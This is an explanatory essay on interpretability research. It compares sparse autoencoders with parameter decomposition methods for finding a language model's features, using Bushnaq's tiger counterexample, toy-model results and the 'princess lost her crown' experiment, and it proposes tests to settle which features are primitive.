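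An SAE would probably recover only the list of animals, because SAEs rely on only a few features being active at a time and the attributes don't meet this condition. It would describe an elephant with one latent for the animal instead of fifty for its attributes, and "size" would probably be missing from its list. Peng and colleagues' proof that a dictionary can be unique doesn't rule this out, because it concerns which sparse dictionary describes the activations, not which directions the circuits read.

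*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the research organisation Apollo Research, makes this distinction in general terms. It separates features of the activations, which help explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which its own computations use. In the comments, the author agreed that the argument isn't conclusive. Bushnaq's counterexample shows that a model could work this way, but it isn't a measurement of a real model. Bushnaq guesses that real models often do work this way, because they contain many circuits that have little reason to share one set of directions.

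### Starting from the weights

The remedy Bushnaq suggests is to find the circuits first and infer the features from the directions they read and write. Parameter decomposition attempts this by splitting up the weights. The following made-up layer has two neurons, one that promotes the word "Bengal" and one that promotes "heavy":

| Neuron | Weight on "large" | Weight on "striped" | Weight on "cat" |
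|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| heavy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Bengal neuron, the conjunction neuron from the earlier example, is active only for the tiger. The weights can be split by column, with one piece for each property, or by row, with one piece for each neuron. For the tiger, the layer needs all three column pieces but only two row pieces. For the lion and the zebra it needs one piece either way, and for the tabby it needs none. A method that minimizes the number of pieces needed will therefore split the weights by row.

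The result has one piece that reads the tiger's whole direction, (1, 1, 1), and another that reads "large". Both are features of this layer, and they don't have to add up to the activations. But the first piece isn't labelled as a combination of three properties, so a researcher has to discover that by comparing its direction with those that other pieces read.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the earliest version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all the weights as one long vector and splits this vector into components. The components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, spanning few directions and few layers. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output for a given input, then keeps a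 preset number of the most important.

Braun and colleagues propose defining a feature as a property of the input that activates one of these components. "Cat or car" would then count as a feature only if the network had machinery dedicated to it. They also suggest that an SAE's latent for Einstein points partly in the same direction as latents about physics because the network applies its physics machinery to whatever lies along that direction. On this account, a vector has parts because several circuits read it, which fits Bushnaq's counterexample well.

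### Toy models with known answers

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks where they had a good idea of the right answer. One type compressed 5 features into 2 dimensions, or 40 into 10. Each feature used its own column of the weight matrix, so the method should have recovered the columns. It found their directions almost perfectly, with cosines of at least 0.996, but the recovered columns were 6 to 11% too short.

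In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons computed 100 simple functions, so each neuron had to contribute to several. The method found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of a second function. When the researchers divided the same neurons between two layers, a component could span both layers, but more of the components mixed functions. The method was also very sensitive to its settings, and each component took up as much memory as the whole network.

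*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduces the computation needed by splitting each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. It also replaces the gradient estimates with random removals. A piece counts as unimportant for an input if removing all or part of it, along with other unimportant pieces, leaves the output unchanged. On the compression networks, the method recovered the columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and lengths within about 3% of the correct ones.

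One of their tests comes close to Bushnaq's counterexample. They took the network that squeezes five features into two dimensions and inserted an identity matrix in the middle. The older method failed on this network, but the stochastic method found five pieces for the input matrix, one for each feature, and two for the inserted matrix, which together span the plane. The same two-dimensional space therefore had five sparse directions for one matrix and two dense ones for the other. The analogy is incomplete, because any two perpendicular directions would have worked for the inserted matrix, whereas "size" and "furriness" are supposed to be meaningful.

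For the network with 100 functions, the researchers were originally unsure whether the output matrix contained a separate mechanism for each function or a single block that is always in use. The older attribution-based method found 100 components there, while the newer stochastic method found 50 pieces that always work together. The researchers believe the newer result, partly because it reproduces the network's computations more cleanly. But because they didn't know the right answer in advance, this test can't independently confirm the stochastic method. In the networks with several layers, the results also varied with the random starting point.

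### From toy models to language models

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended the stochastic method to transformers. The method recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model of an induction head, and in GPT-2 small it found pieces that corresponded to "golf" and "basketball". These could be basic entries or compositions, for the same reason as the Bengal piece.

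Bushnaq and colleagues applied the 2026 successor, adversarial parameter decomposition, to the model with 67 million weights. The method can split a matrix into more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training penalises the total importance, with an extra penalty for pieces that are important on many inputs. It then removes pieces as far as their importance allows and requires the model's predictions to stay the same. Some removals are random, as in the stochastic method, and an adversary chooses others to do the most damage.

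Without the adversary, a decomposition could have a separate piece for every input, with all the others marked unimportant. The adversary prevents this because it can leave any combination of the unimportant pieces switched on, and these pieces would then interfere with each other and spoil the output.

The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces available, and on average 205 of them mattered at each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original, each run used between 6,500 and 7,000, under a slightly different definition of use. Transcoders, SAE-like networks that imitate a layer's computation, used more latents whenever they had more. The decomposition's stable count suggests that the number of pieces reflects something about the model, though the pieces themselves could still differ between runs.

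Some of the pieces overlap, so even within a single matrix the model doesn't divide words neatly into separate categories. In one attention layer, one piece responds to "it" and another to "there", "here" and "it". A third piece, which responds to forms of "to be", attends to both the others, mainly through a single head.

The most relevant case for "tiger" is the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. One of the two main routes to this prediction starts from first-layer pieces that respond to "princess". The last attention layer then carries the information that she is female to the position of "lost". Removing a single attention output piece on this route made "his" the top prediction. A graph of only six pieces was enough to predict "her" for both "princess" and "lady".

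This looks like a shared part that the model reads from a more complex concept, as "striped" might be read from "tiger". It gives some support to the use claim, but the account is incomplete. When an adversary could switch the other pieces on or off, the six pieces gave "her" a probability below 0.05%. A more robust graph had 150 pieces, but the adversary could still lower the probability to 44.3%. One piece on the route also responds in unrelated scientific contexts. The study didn't look for another circuit that reads "princess" as a whole, which would be the other half of Bushnaq's pattern.

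The decomposition also has more general weaknesses. The model's prediction loss was 2.72 with all the pieces switched on, almost the same as the original's 2.71, but it rose to 2.94 with only the pieces rated above zero in importance. The original had reached that loss after about 12% of its training. Predictions also became completely unlike the original's when the adversary had 320 steps instead of 20 to search for damaging removals. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every such attack, because an adversary can add up tiny effects from many unused circuits, but they consider this one less robust than it should be.

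Editing the model is a more practical check. Bushnaq and colleagues changed what one piece writes so that the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A conventional fine-tuning method did this with fewer side effects when given 947 examples, and they admit they chose a favourable case. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, performance improved when the author trained only the piece whose description mentioned only German. Both results suggest that the pieces capture something real, but neither shows whether a piece is a basic concept or a derived one.

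In May 2026, the developers called the approach "more-or-less ready" for use at scale, in an announcement read on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) has since trained parameter decompositions on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B, with up to 36,864 components and an average of 32 active. Qwen3-8B has more than a hundred times as many weights as the model in the princess experiment, and it should encode much more information about tigers.

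### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could test Bushnaq's argument on a model of that size by looking in one layer for two kinds of piece. One kind would matter for facts specific to tigers, such as the link with Bengal, and the other for the coats of tigers, zebras and okapis. Removing the Bengal piece should damage the model's answers about Bengal but not about stripes, and removing the "striped" piece should do the opposite.

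They could then take the direction that the Bengal piece reads and measure how much of it lies in the space spanned by the attribute directions. If nearly all of it does, the model has two overlapping sets of features, as in the original counterexample. If nearly none does, the Bengal piece reads an identity component, and one dictionary of attributes and identities is enough. If there is no Bengal piece and the model retrieves the fact through a separate piece for each attribute, the attributes are the better candidates for primitives.

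The list of attributes would have to be short and fixed in advance. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, fifty random directions would account for only about 1.2% of the squared length of another random direction, so a much higher share would be unlikely to be chance. With 4,096 independent directions, the share would always be 100%, whatever attributes they represented.

Researchers could confirm the result by removing the whole attribute part of the tiger's vector. A piece of the model that reads only attributes would then get no signal, while one that reads an identity component would be unaffected. Removing only the stripes wouldn't be enough, because with fifty equal attributes it would lower the signal by only 2%.

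Bushnaq and colleagues left out the embedding, but the decomposition would also have to include it, since the recipe for "tiger" may be stored there. The same pieces should appear when the researchers repeat the decomposition from different random starting points. If each run found a different set, the disagreement over primitives would come from the method, not the model.
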